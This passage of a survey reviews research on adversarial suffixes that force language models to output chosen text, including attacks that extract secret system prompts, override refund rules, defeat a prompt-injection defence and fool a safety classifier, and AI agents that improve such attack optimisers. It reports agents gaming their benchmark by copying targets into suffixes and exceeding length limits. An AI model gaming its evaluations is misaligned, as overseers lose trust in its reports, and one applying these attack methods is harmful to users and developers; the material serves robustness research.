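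Bhargava and colleagues prove a different kind of limit for a single self-attention layer, whose output at each position is a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens. Some of what the original text contributes will usually point away from the output the attacker wants. Let L be the size of that unwanted part when there are no added tokens. The added tokens have to cancel it, and each of them can contribute only a limited amount. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

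L > k · γ, where γ = (e^α / g) · σ · M

Here M is the maximum length of an added token's vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch that vector. The fraction e^α / g is the largest attention score an added token could receive divided by the total score the original tokens receive. If L is 3 and γ is 0.5, five added tokens can't be enough, but six might be.

The theorem can show that an output is unreachable, but not that one is reachable. It covers a single layer, whereas real models have dozens with other operations in between, and it assumes a limit on the length of the vectors. The bound can also be very loose, because α appears in an exponent and its value assumes that the added tokens align perfectly with what the layer attends to. So the theorem doesn't give a token count for a whole model.

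### Ten tokens in front of a passage

To count the tokens needed, Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a string that would make a model produce a chosen token immediately after each passage. They built strings of up to three tokens one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary for each new token and keeping the best one. For strings of four, six, eight and ten tokens, they used GCG with 34 steps and 768 candidates per step. They stopped at the first length that worked.

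The three models were base models, which predict text but have had no training to act as assistants or refuse requests. This is how often ten tokens or fewer were enough:

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

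The top row reports an easy test. Developers train these models to predict exactly that token, so the models often need little help to produce it. The 75 most likely tokens are a harder test, but they make up only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, the search failed on more than half of them.

A longer search might have found strings that work for the failed targets, so the 46.4% is a minimum. For the true next token, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the maximum length grew, but Bhargava and colleagues didn't test whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

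Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make a few of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. Among the random targets that the search did reach, a token's initial rank was almost unrelated to how many added tokens it needed. A developer therefore can't assume an output is safe just because it is normally very unlikely.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had already applied control theory to language models, but mainly to meaningful sentences. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with low probability, and that designers can add safeguards to steer it away from undesirable states. Bhargava and colleagues allow gibberish in both the text and the control input, which makes their version more relevant to computed strings.

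### Can a long enough prompt produce any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make a much broader claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

They describe the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

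P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

The weight α is the share of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Safety training may have made it tiny. But a prompt works as evidence about which component the text comes from, and every sentence typical of the bad component increases that component's weight. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then after n sentences the odds in favour of the bad component are

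α / (1 − α) · e^(βn)

However small α is, the exponential eventually overtakes it. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score must come to the score that defines the bad component. Their estimates for Llama models put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Suppose that log 1/α is 20, so the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, and that β is 10. For an ε of 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences would do. Having the model write 100 replies and selecting the best-behaved one would increase the required length by less than half a sentence.

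Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B-chat. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from the copy, and fed them to the original. The original came to resemble the copy after about three sentences, and telling the original in a system prompt to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The copy was only a stand-in for the bad component, because nobody knows how to extract a model's real components, if it has any.

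The theorem requires the bad component to behave badly after every possible prompt, and further sentences to keep distinguishing it from the good one. A non-zero probability of bad behavior isn't sufficient by itself. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and insults the user in one reply out of a thousand, no prompt can make the insults more common. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the model doesn't contain one component that always insults people and another that never does. A model that could abandon a hostile character halfway through a text would also violate the theorem's assumptions.

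Exact strings fit the framework even less well. Applying the theorem to a random four-token string would require a component of the model that produces that string regardless of the preceding text, and there is no reason to expect one. So the theorem may help explain why long prompts can bring out a persona, but it can't predict how many prompt tokens it takes to produce an exact output.

### Overwriting a random text

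Fort measured this on Pythia-70M, an open base model with about a hundredth as many parameters as Falcon-7b. Each test began with a context of 40 random tokens and a random target of one, two or four tokens. The attacker could replace the first *a* tokens of the context.

The search tries all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary at one position and keeps the one that makes the target most likely. It then moves to another position and never changes a token it has already chosen. Replacing 12 tokens takes about 600,000 evaluations, more than twice as many as a standard GCG run, although each evaluation takes little compute on such a small model.

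| Target tokens | Replaced tokens needed | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 0.085 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.120 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 0.120 | 8.4 |

The attack multiplier is the number of target tokens the attacker can control per attack token. Attack resistance is the number of bits the attacker has to control in the input to control one bit of the output. Choosing one token out of 50,304 takes log₂ 50,304 = 15.6 bits, so for the four-token target the sum is

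(33.4 × 15.6) / (4 × 15.6) = 521 / 62.4 ≈ 8.4

The 15.6 cancels out because the input and the output both consist of tokens. Fort reports an overall multiplier of 0.12, meaning that each target token requires about 8.3 replaced tokens. This describes the two longer targets well, but a single-token target needs nearly 12. Fort presents 0.12 as an average of all three multipliers weighted by their errors, but that average is closer to 0.1.

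Fort scores each run by the fraction of target tokens that the model predicts correctly, fits a curve to the scores, and defines the number of tokens needed as the point where the curve crosses 50%. With 33.4 replaced tokens, then, the model gets an average of two of the four target tokens right. If each token had an independent 50% chance, all four would be right in only one of 16 runs on average. An attacker who needs the complete string would have to replace more tokens, and 33.4 is already five-sixths of the context.

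When the target is a single random token, the two experiments give similar results. Fort had to replace 11.7 tokens to succeed half the time, and Bhargava and colleagues succeeded 46% of the time with up to ten added tokens. The models, texts and search methods all differed, so the similarity may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the headline results differ mostly because the experiments used different targets. Ten tokens are plenty to produce a word that was already likely, but they give only about an even chance of producing an arbitrary one.

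### Changing vectors instead of tokens

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. Fort also tested an attacker who can change these vectors, or activations, directly. This makes the search much easier because the numbers, like pixel values, can change gradually. Fort used 300 steps of a standard optimiser, with random contexts and targets as before.

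In Pythia-70M, control over the vector at one position was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens, roughly 200 times as many as control over one token. Most of the difference comes from the amount of information the attacker controls. Each vector contains 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a token. The attack resistance is

8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7

The activation attack is therefore far stronger per position but less efficient per bit. Fort's explanation is that models are trained on vectors that represent real tokens, and the attacker's vectors are unlike any of those.

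Comparing 21.7 with 8.3 is risky, however, because 16 bits is only how the computer stores each number, and the model may be insensitive to most of that precision. If only six of the 16 bits affected its output, the resistance would be about 8, close to the figure for tokens.

Fort suggests that adversarial attacks work because attackers control an input with many more dimensions than the output they want to determine. If so, wider vectors should give the attacker proportionally more control, and attack resistance should be about the same in every model. The results support this only roughly:

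| Model | Numbers per vector | Target tokens per position | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The attack resistance values in the table run from 15 to 49, a wider range than the "remarkably stable" one of about 16 to 25 that Fort describes in the abstract. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and equally wide vectors, yet one is nearly twice as resistant as the other, so training must matter as well as size. The pattern holds better within the Pythia family, although an attacker has less control per position over the largest model than over the next largest.

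An attacker can control the output by changing only part of a vector. In a model with 1,024 numbers per vector, changing 25 of the numbers at the first position was enough to make the model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it recite a poem of about 40 tokens.

Fort also made a single change work on several texts at once, with a different target output for each. In Pythia-1.4B, one position could control about 124 tokens with one text. With two, four and eight texts, this fell to 71, 34 and 17 tokens per text. The total stayed roughly constant, so the texts shared a fixed amount of control. An attacker who wants the same output for every text would probably lose less, because the change would not have to produce different targets.

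To test the effect of distance, Fort placed random tokens between the altered vectors and the point where Pythia-70M began to write. The attack multiplier stayed at about 24 up to roughly 100 tokens, then declined with the logarithm of the distance. The attack still had a considerable effect across the model's full context. Fort didn't repeat this test with replaced tokens instead of altered vectors, and Bhargava and colleagues never had more than 32 tokens between their strings and the output. So these experiments don't establish how well a short string of real tokens would work at the start of a long document.

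Few attackers can change activations. Users of a commercial chatbot can't. Someone running an open model on their own computer can, but they could just as easily edit the output. Fort points to two more realistic cases. Some retrieval systems store documents as vectors and insert those vectors into the model without turning them back into text, so whoever controls the retrieval system controls some of the activations. Models that accept images convert them into vectors and place them among the text vectors.

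In both cases, some outsiders have less freedom than Fort's attacker, who could set all 512 numbers at will. A person who uploads an image chooses its pixels, and the image encoder determines the vectors. A person who plants a document usually chooses only its words. They may be able to push the vectors in a useful direction, but they can't choose every number. Fort therefore treats the activation results as an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is.

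### From small models to larger ones

Eight tokens per target token is also an upper bound, but on the number of tokens an attacker needs. A search that revised its earlier choices might need fewer, and stronger optimisers have since forced models to output much longer strings. The bound applies only to Pythia-70M, random text and Fort's 50% threshold, so a different model could require more tokens.

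Random targets probably make the attacker's job harder. In ordinary text, earlier tokens help predict later ones, as when "the capital of" makes a place name likely, but each token of a random string is as hard to predict as the one before. The effect of random contexts is harder to guess. After a random context, the attacker has no strongly favored continuation to override, whereas a coherent passage might keep the model's output on the same subject.

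Model size alone may matter less than expected. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked several families of models on classification tasks and found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. This makes small model size less likely to be the only reason the token counts are so low. But forcing a model to choose a label is much easier than forcing it to output an exact string, and nearly all commercial models have safety training. Two chat models of the same size can also differ a lot in robustness, as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat did when GCG was used to force exact strings.

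In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied reachable sets again, using newer models and ordinary prompts. They measured a property of the whole reply, such as its length or formality, instead of aiming for particular tokens. They count a result as controllable only if users can reach it from nearly every opening of the conversation, not just one, though the prompts needed may differ.

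Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible results into N bins, send the model random requests, and record which bins its replies land in. To find, with confidence 1 − δ, every bin that at least a fraction p of requests would reach, they need

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

requests. With ten bins, a p of 5% and 95% confidence, that is 104 requests. The calculation needs no information about how the model works.

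In one test, three models with three to four billion parameters were asked for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models could cover the full range from at least 90% of openings. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Larger versions of Qwen3 were more controllable, up to the largest version tested, with 14 billion parameters, but that version still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random.

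These results seem to conflict with those of Bhargava and colleagues, who could often use a few well-chosen tokens to make a model produce a very unlikely one, but the two groups looked for inputs differently. Bhargava and colleagues optimised a string for each target, while Cheng and colleagues sampled the kinds of request a user might make, which leaves out any result produced by less than a fraction p of those requests.

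A later paper, *Controllable AI* (2026), overstates the formality result. It describes most of the range as provably unreachable for Gemma3-4B without examples, whatever sequence of permitted inputs the user tries. The sampling method can't establish that, because a rare input could reach the missing range without appearing in the sample. Adversarial suffixes are extremely rare inputs, and 104 random requests would almost certainly not include one. An attacker with an optimiser can therefore easily control a model that its users find hard to control.

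## Forcing a chosen string word for word

Most of the models in those token counts were base models. Developers train chat models to hold a conversation, so a reply of one arbitrary string is further from what these models normally produce. Geiping and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can force such a reply anyway. In their numbers test, 256 computed tokens made Llama-2-7B-chat reply with a preset 15-digit number every time. The same kind of attack also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version, so size alone did not prevent it.

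To score an attack, Geiping and colleagues sample 50 replies, measure how much of the target appears in each, and take the average. A score of 100% means every reply contained the whole target. A score of 31% could mean that 31% of the replies contained the whole target or that every reply contained about a third of it.

### Restricted characters and shorter strings

Geiping and colleagues also limited which tokens the attacker could use. These are the scores of some of the strings they published for Llama-2-7B-chat, both for the numbers test and for making the model repeat a system prompt it had been told to keep secret:

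| Tokens allowed | Size of the set | Numbers test | Repeating the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII text | 25,420 | 100% | 69% and 73% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 100% | 82% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 100% | 80% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | not reported | 63% |
| Single characters | 94 | 31% | not reported |

Each percentage describes a single string, so small differences mean little, but an attacker clearly doesn't need words or even letters. The system-prompt strings are also universal, since Geiping and colleagues scored them on prompts they had not used in the optimisation.

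Realistic attacks became hard to find once the optimiser was limited to the 64 invisible characters, or to the 48 tokens that produce letters covered in accent marks. The invisible characters would have been the most useful set for an attacker who wants to hide a string from a human reader.

The Chinese set could be used against someone who can't read Chinese and pastes a passage into a chatbot for translation. Geiping and colleagues computed a passage of Chinese characters that made the model reply with a web address of their choosing. Only someone who reads Chinese would recognise the passage as gibberish. The attack worked with a well-known link that was probably in the model's training data, and also with one that was not in that data.

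Much shorter strings worked for shorter targets. Geiping and colleagues used 8 to 16 tokens to make several chat models swear at the user in two words. The best strings scored 100% on Llama-2-7B-chat and two other models, while the published examples for Llama-2-13B-chat and Amber-Safe scored 43% and 33%. Sixteen tokens also made Llama-2-7B-chat end the conversation immediately, whatever text came before them.

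Geiping and colleagues then varied the length of both the attack and the target number. Longer targets needed longer attacks, roughly in proportion, though the attack may have to grow faster than the target. The results were too noisy to settle this because the outcome of each search depends partly on luck. The researchers chose the 256-token length in the original test, and it wasn't the minimum, so 256 divided by 15 isn't comparable to Fort's eight tokens per target token. The required length also depends on the optimiser, and they used GCG throughout.

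### Goals beyond jailbreaks

Forcing an exact string can serve a further goal, such as obtaining a refund. In one test, Llama-2-7B-chat played a car dealership's customer service chatbot, with a system prompt that repeatedly forbade refunds. Adding 64 tokens made it promise a full refund in every sampled reply. When the added tokens had to be non-alphabetic, the success rate fell to 10%, so this task depended much more on words than the numbers test did.

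Another attack was meant to waste the provider's computing power. Its target string was a short greeting repeated 24 times, which is harmless in itself. Under attack, the model's average reply length rose from about 128 tokens to 6,019. Once the repetition had pushed the model out of its usual chat format, it produced gibberish rather than more greetings and failed to stop. A provider can prevent most of the damage by limiting the length of replies.

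Geiping and colleagues also optimised attacks to make every response in a list of common refusals unlikely. The Llama-2 models often still refused, but in Shakespearean English, which satisfied the objective without helping the attacker. An exact target avoids this problem because only one string satisfies it.

### Why the strings work

The same elements recur in the optimised strings, even though the strings look random. Many contain fragments of programming commands. Geiping and colleagues think these fragments lead the model to treat the text as code and continue it with the command's output, even if it would never say that in conversation. Other strings switch between languages, include instructions to write or answer something, or contain what look like orders being passed on to imaginary people by name.

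Some strings seem to confuse the model about who is speaking. They leave a bracket or quotation mark open in the user's message. The model then closes it in its reply, as though still completing the same passage, and often behaves normally afterward. This fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that the style of a passage can outweigh the markers around it.

The optimiser also kept choosing "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that rarely occur in the training text. They get into the vocabulary when developers build it from unrepresentative data, so developers could remove them.

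None of these elements seems essential. When Geiping and colleagues removed brackets and other code-like tokens, extracting system prompts became harder but not impossible. They describe what the optimiser tends to find in these models, but they don't explain why an arbitrary string of symbols can produce a particular number.

Most of these results come from Llama-2, and GCG has done less well against some newer models. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B on 17% and 21% of requests from two standard collections, but Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, on only 5% and 0%. The paper measured jailbreaks rather than exact strings, so a newer model might still fail the numbers test. A weak result could also reflect the optimiser's limits more than the model's strength.

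### Agents that rewrite the optimiser

By 2026, AI agents were improving the optimisers. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of more than 30 published attacks and told it to develop a better one. The agent changes the algorithm that searches for attack strings rather than writing the strings itself. It tests each new version on a set of targets, looks at the loss and tries again.

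In the main task, the algorithm has to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens. There is no other text in the prompt apart from any chat formatting. Each search has a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Panfilov and colleagues count two operations per parameter for every token the model processes, so for 25 tokens and a model with seven billion parameters the budget covers

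10¹⁷ / (2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25) ≈ 286,000 evaluations

if none of it goes on gradients. That is slightly more than a standard GCG run. A fixed budget matters because otherwise a slow method could win simply by running for longer.

Panfilov and colleagues chose random targets to measure the quality of the optimiser separately from tricks that suit a particular goal. Chat models fairly naturally open with agreement, and many jailbreak methods exploit this, for example by concentrating on the first word, but it doesn't help with a random sequence. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search relied on a template, the single word "Sure" and reused suffixes, and it ranked near the bottom once Panfilov and colleagues had removed all three. A low rank in this test therefore doesn't mean that a method is a poor jailbreak.

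The agent developed its algorithms on five targets for each of three models. Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on new targets and on two further models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared the results with 33 earlier methods, and also used a standard tuning program to search for better settings for 25 of these, with 100 trials each. The table shows the loss for five of the methods (lower is better):

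| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Claude's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Tuned I-GCG, a variant of GCG, had the lowest average of the earlier methods, and Claude's version 82 clearly beat it. But tuned GCG did better than any of Claude's algorithms on Llama-2-7B, as did ADC with its original settings on Gemma-2-2B. The tuning program also ran only on Qwen, whereas Claude could learn from three models.

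### Old ideas in a new combination

Claude beat the best tuned method on the training targets within six attempts. Its most successful algorithms combine two techniques that other researchers published in 2024.

ADC, like Biswas and colleagues' method, adjusts weights over the whole vocabulary at every position at once. But the attacker eventually has to choose one real token for each position, and a blend of many tokens may work when no single token does. ADC therefore reduces the number of candidate tokens as the attack improves. If the model still gets w target tokens wrong on average, each position keeps about 2^w candidates, which is 32 when five target tokens are wrong, two when one is wrong, and one when all are right.

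The other technique changes how the gradient is calculated. Each layer of a language model adds the result of its processing to a copy of its input. The technique reduces the part of the gradient that comes through the processing, which gives more weight to the part that comes through the copied input. Its inventors had used it with GCG, and Claude applied a milder form to ADC.

Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same combination in a separate run. Its version differs from one of Claude's best only in a few settings, and it reached a similar loss on new targets for Qwen. Most of Claude's versions also only adjusted the settings of an earlier one. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm in these versions. The gain came from trying many combinations of existing ideas, which suggests that researchers had not fully exploited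 their own methods.

It was also fairly cheap. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, and the experiments used five high-end graphics processors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take less than a day and a half.

### What a loss of 0.27 means

For random targets, Panfilov and colleagues report only losses, not how often the model produced the complete string. These losses don't establish that 15 tokens can control ten target tokens, a ratio of 1.5 to one, compared with Fort's eight to one.

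The reported losses appear to be averages per target token. Spreading the probability evenly over Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12 per token, and the weakest methods score around that level or worse. An average loss of 0.27 corresponds to a probability of 76% per token, so a suffix with exactly that loss would give all ten tokens a combined probability of

e^(−0.27 × 10) ≈ 7%

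The total loss doesn't show whether the attack works when the model always picks its most likely token. If each of the ten target tokens has a probability of 76%, the model will produce the whole string every time. If nine are certain and the tenth has a probability of 7%, the total loss is the same, but the model will probably pick a different token there and never produce the string. The losses also varied a lot between targets, so Claude's algorithm may have forced some strings completely and missed others.

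Losses are still useful for ranking optimisers. *TROPT* (2026) ranks 14 of them by the loss they reach with equal compute, and checks the comparison against their jailbreaking success. But only a count of exact matches shows how many tokens an attacker needs.

### Putting the target in the input

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a much simpler solution to the random-target task. A 15-token suffix has room for a ten-token target, so it started the search from an input that already contained the target. On new targets for Qwen, this reached a loss of 0.04, lower than any genuine optimiser's. Panfilov and colleagues considered the trick valid but irrelevant, so they left it out of the main comparison and told the agent not to use it. The best algorithm GPT-5.5 wrote without the trick had a loss of 2.10, much worse than Claude's but slightly better than tuned I-GCG's 2.24.

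In another run, Claude took shortcuts too. After about 95 versions, it began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random starting points and reuse suffixes from earlier attempts. These changes lowered the loss on the training target but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5's trick is more interesting because it worked on new targets.

Random targets prevent an optimiser from exploiting the target's meaning, but the suffix can still contain the target for the model to copy. Shortening the suffix wouldn't solve this, because by Bhargava and colleagues' counting argument, an attacker needs at least t tokens to be able to force every possible output of t tokens, and a suffix that long can contain the target. Researchers have to forbid copying explicitly or restrict the tokens so that the attack can't contain the target, as Geiping and colleagues did when they used Chinese characters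 to produce a web address.

By the same argument, a plain request is hard to improve on. Asking a model to repeat a string takes the t tokens of the string and a few more for the instruction. If the model complies, this is close to the minimum length for arbitrary strings, and it needs no gradients, computing budget or access to the weights. An optimised suffix that makes a cooperative model print a random string therefore achieves very little that the user couldn't achieve by asking.

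Optimised strings sometimes include a request for the target text too. Several of Geiping and colleagues' short strings contain the swear words they were meant to produce, or a misspelled version of them, surrounded by fragments of code. Llama-2's developers had trained it to respond politely to abuse, so including the words was probably not enough and the surrounding tokens were needed too. To measure how much those tokens contributed, a study would need to compare the string's success rate with that of a plain request of similar length. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of the string's strength than its success rate alone.

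### A model that ignores the request

Panfilov and colleagues' other test uses a model trained to ignore such requests. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in documents, which are placed in a separate, untrusted part of the input. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday requests, injected instructions succeeded 95.7% of the time against the original Llama-3.3-70B and 0.5% against the defended version, Meta-SecAlign-70B.

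Panfilov and colleagues took 50 requests from the same collection and tried to make the defended model answer with the single word "Hacked". They appended a 20-token suffix to the untrusted document and gave each attack ten times as much compute as in the random-target task.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Injected instructions without a suffix (Chen and colleagues' test) | 0.5% |
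| Best earlier optimiser, original settings | 56% |
| Best earlier optimiser, tuned | 82% |
| Best algorithm from GPT-5.5, without copying | 92% |
| Best algorithms from Claude and Kimi | 100% |

The first row comes from a separate experiment, so its gap from the other rows is approximate, but far too large for differences in the test cases to explain. The optimised suffix achieves something here that asking can't. GPT-5.5's copying trick had the lowest loss on random targets but did worse on this model than the best tuned method.

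However, in the examples that Panfilov and colleagues published, the document also contains a plain sentence telling the model to print the word, just before the 20 computed tokens. The suffix got the model to obey a request that it would otherwise almost always have ignored. Many of the suffixes also contain readable fragments that repeat the request in other words. Forcing this model to print a string seems to consist partly of finding a way to ask that its training didn't cover.

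The agents also contributed less than the 100% success rate suggests. Tuning an existing method was enough to break the defence in 41 of the 50 cases, and the new algorithms broke it in the other nine. Panfilov and colleagues singled out one of Claude's algorithms, version 63, partly because it did so well on this model. Version 82, which had the lowest loss in training, succeeded in 98% of cases. On the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, with a tenth of the computing budget, Kimi's best algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

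The algorithm carried over from the random-target task even though the agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign, but the attacker still has to compute suffixes using the weights of the model under attack. That is possible here because Chen and colleagues released the weights. The experiment didn't test transfer to closed models, and its one-word target provides little evidence about whether the attack could force a defended model to produce a long passage. The same approach also improved attacks on an open safety classifier, fooling it in up to 40% of test cases in one run, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods.

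Panfilov and colleagues fed the suffixes to the model as token numbers. A real attacker plants text, which the application may split into different tokens, so some of the 50 successful suffixes might fail. They also ran the 70B model with its weights compressed to four bits, and a suffix computed for the compressed version might not work as well on the full one.

*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a test without the first of these weaknesses. The researchers used the same procedure to attack their own defence against prompt injection, with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as the agent. They converted each suffix into text, rebuilt the prompt around it and carried out whatever action the model then requested. The attack that eventually succeeded was derived from Kimi's algorithm. It used 120 tokens instead of 20 and aimed to make the model take an action, which is more useful to an attacker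 than making it output a single word.

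## Tampering with the worked examples in a prompt

Many prompts contain worked examples along with the user's question. An attacker can sometimes change the answer by editing the examples, without adding anything next to the question.

Developers include worked examples in prompts because a language model can infer a task from a few solved cases without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Isaac Newton was English, and then begins a sentence about Thomas Edison. The model continues with "American". The prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality, so the examples alone define the task, and someone who edits them can change it.

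### A suffix on every example

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, append a few computed tokens to the text of each example and leave the instruction, the examples' labels and the user's question unchanged. The added tokens are a suffix to each example, but the example's label, any further examples and the question follow them, so this is also a context-injection attack.

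They assume that the attacker is a "model publisher", who has the model's weights and controls examples that the application adds out of the user's sight. The attacker picks a wrong label as the target and looks for strings δ₁ to δ_N that minimise

−log p(wrong label | instruction, (x₁ + δ₁, y₁), …, (x_N + δ_N, y_N), question)

where x is the text of an example and y its label. This is the token-forcing loss with a label as the target, which is much easier to force than an exact string.

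Here is a sentiment task with two examples, where [A] and [B] stand for the added tokens and the probabilities are invented:

| Part of the prompt | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Is the last review positive or negative? | unchanged |
| Example 1 | "A dull, clumsy film": negative | "A dull, clumsy film [A]": negative |
| Example 2 | "Warm and very funny": positive | "Warm and very funny [B]": positive |
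| Question | "A waste of an evening" | unchanged |
| Probability of "positive" | 5% | 82% |

The search works much like GCG, applied to [A] and [B] together. The loss starts at 3.0, which corresponds to a 5% probability of "positive". If a better [A] lowers the loss to 1.2, the probability rises to 30%, and if a better [B] then lowers the loss to 0.2, it reaches 82%. The model now calls a scathing review positive, although both examples still have the right labels.

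Zhou and colleagues call their method greedy gradient-guided injection, or GGI. For sentiment tasks, they computed the tokens on two questions and tested them on 1,000 others, so the same tokens had to work across questions.

### Results on sentiment and news

The target was always "positive", so the effect appears in the accuracy on negative reviews. These are the results on SST-2, a collection of film reviews, with eight examples in the prompt except in the last column:

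| Model | No attack | Typing errors | Random token search | Greedy token search | GGI | GGI, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93% | 89% | 29% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 81% | 84% | 80% | 0.8% | 42% |
| LLaMA-13B | 90% | 88% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 86% | 68% | 85% | 0% | 73% |

With eight examples, GGI made every model answer "positive" almost every time. The two token searches that don't use gradients worked on some models and failed on others. Llama-3.1-8B, the newest of the four, barely changed its answers when the prompt had only two examples, and on a second set of film reviews its accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 92% to 88%.

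More examples give the attacker more tokens to work with, but they didn't always make the attack more effective. In a test of GGI on a news task with four topics, the goal was to make LLaMA-7B label every article "tech". The model still labelled 20% of sports articles correctly with four examples, and 56% with eight. The paper describes the attack as a near-total success in both settings, but that is true only for GPT2-XL, the other model tested.

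The typing errors in the table replace letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. They had little effect on these four models, though they cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy on negative reviews to 9%. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found such edits more effective. Its attack inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or replaces whole words, and needs only the probabilities of the labels. It ranks the words in the examples by importance and tries each kind of edit on them in turn, keeping whichever most reduces the probability of the right answer. Every edited example must stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

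On LLaMA-7B, this changed 42% of correct answers on SST-2 with one example and 56% with eight. On DBpedia, a task with 14 categories, the rates were 59% and 98%. But Wang and colleagues computed these edits separately for each question, so the attacker had to know the question in advance. When they reused edits on new questions, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94% to 71%. Computing the edits over 15 questions lowered it to 55%. This version is closer to Zhou and colleagues' test, and it suggests that part of GGI's advantage over character edits comes from testing on questions the attacker hasn't seen.

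GGI's tokens also worked when Zhou and colleagues attached them to different examples or moved them from one collection of film reviews to the other. They call this transferability, but they didn't test whether the tokens transfer between models.

### Examples that lead to a jailbreak

The same method can target an agreeable opening to the model's reply instead of a label. The attacker inserts computed tokens into examples that pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Such examples can weaken a model's refusals even without the computed tokens. With four examples, the plain version succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna-7B and GGI on 97%. On Mistral-7B, the plain version already reached 98%, which left little room for improvement. The difference was largest on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where plain examples succeeded 1.5% of the time and GGI 62%.

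These rates are probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG and a variant of it, and found that a similarly simple check, based on how a reply begins, greatly overestimates success compared with GPT-4o's judgement of the content.

### Adding clean examples

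The obvious remedy is to add examples that nobody has tampered with. Zhou and colleagues put a few clean examples, such as two, either before or after the altered ones. They also tried Onion, a filter that removes words which look out of place. This is the accuracy on negative reviews from SST-2 with four altered examples:

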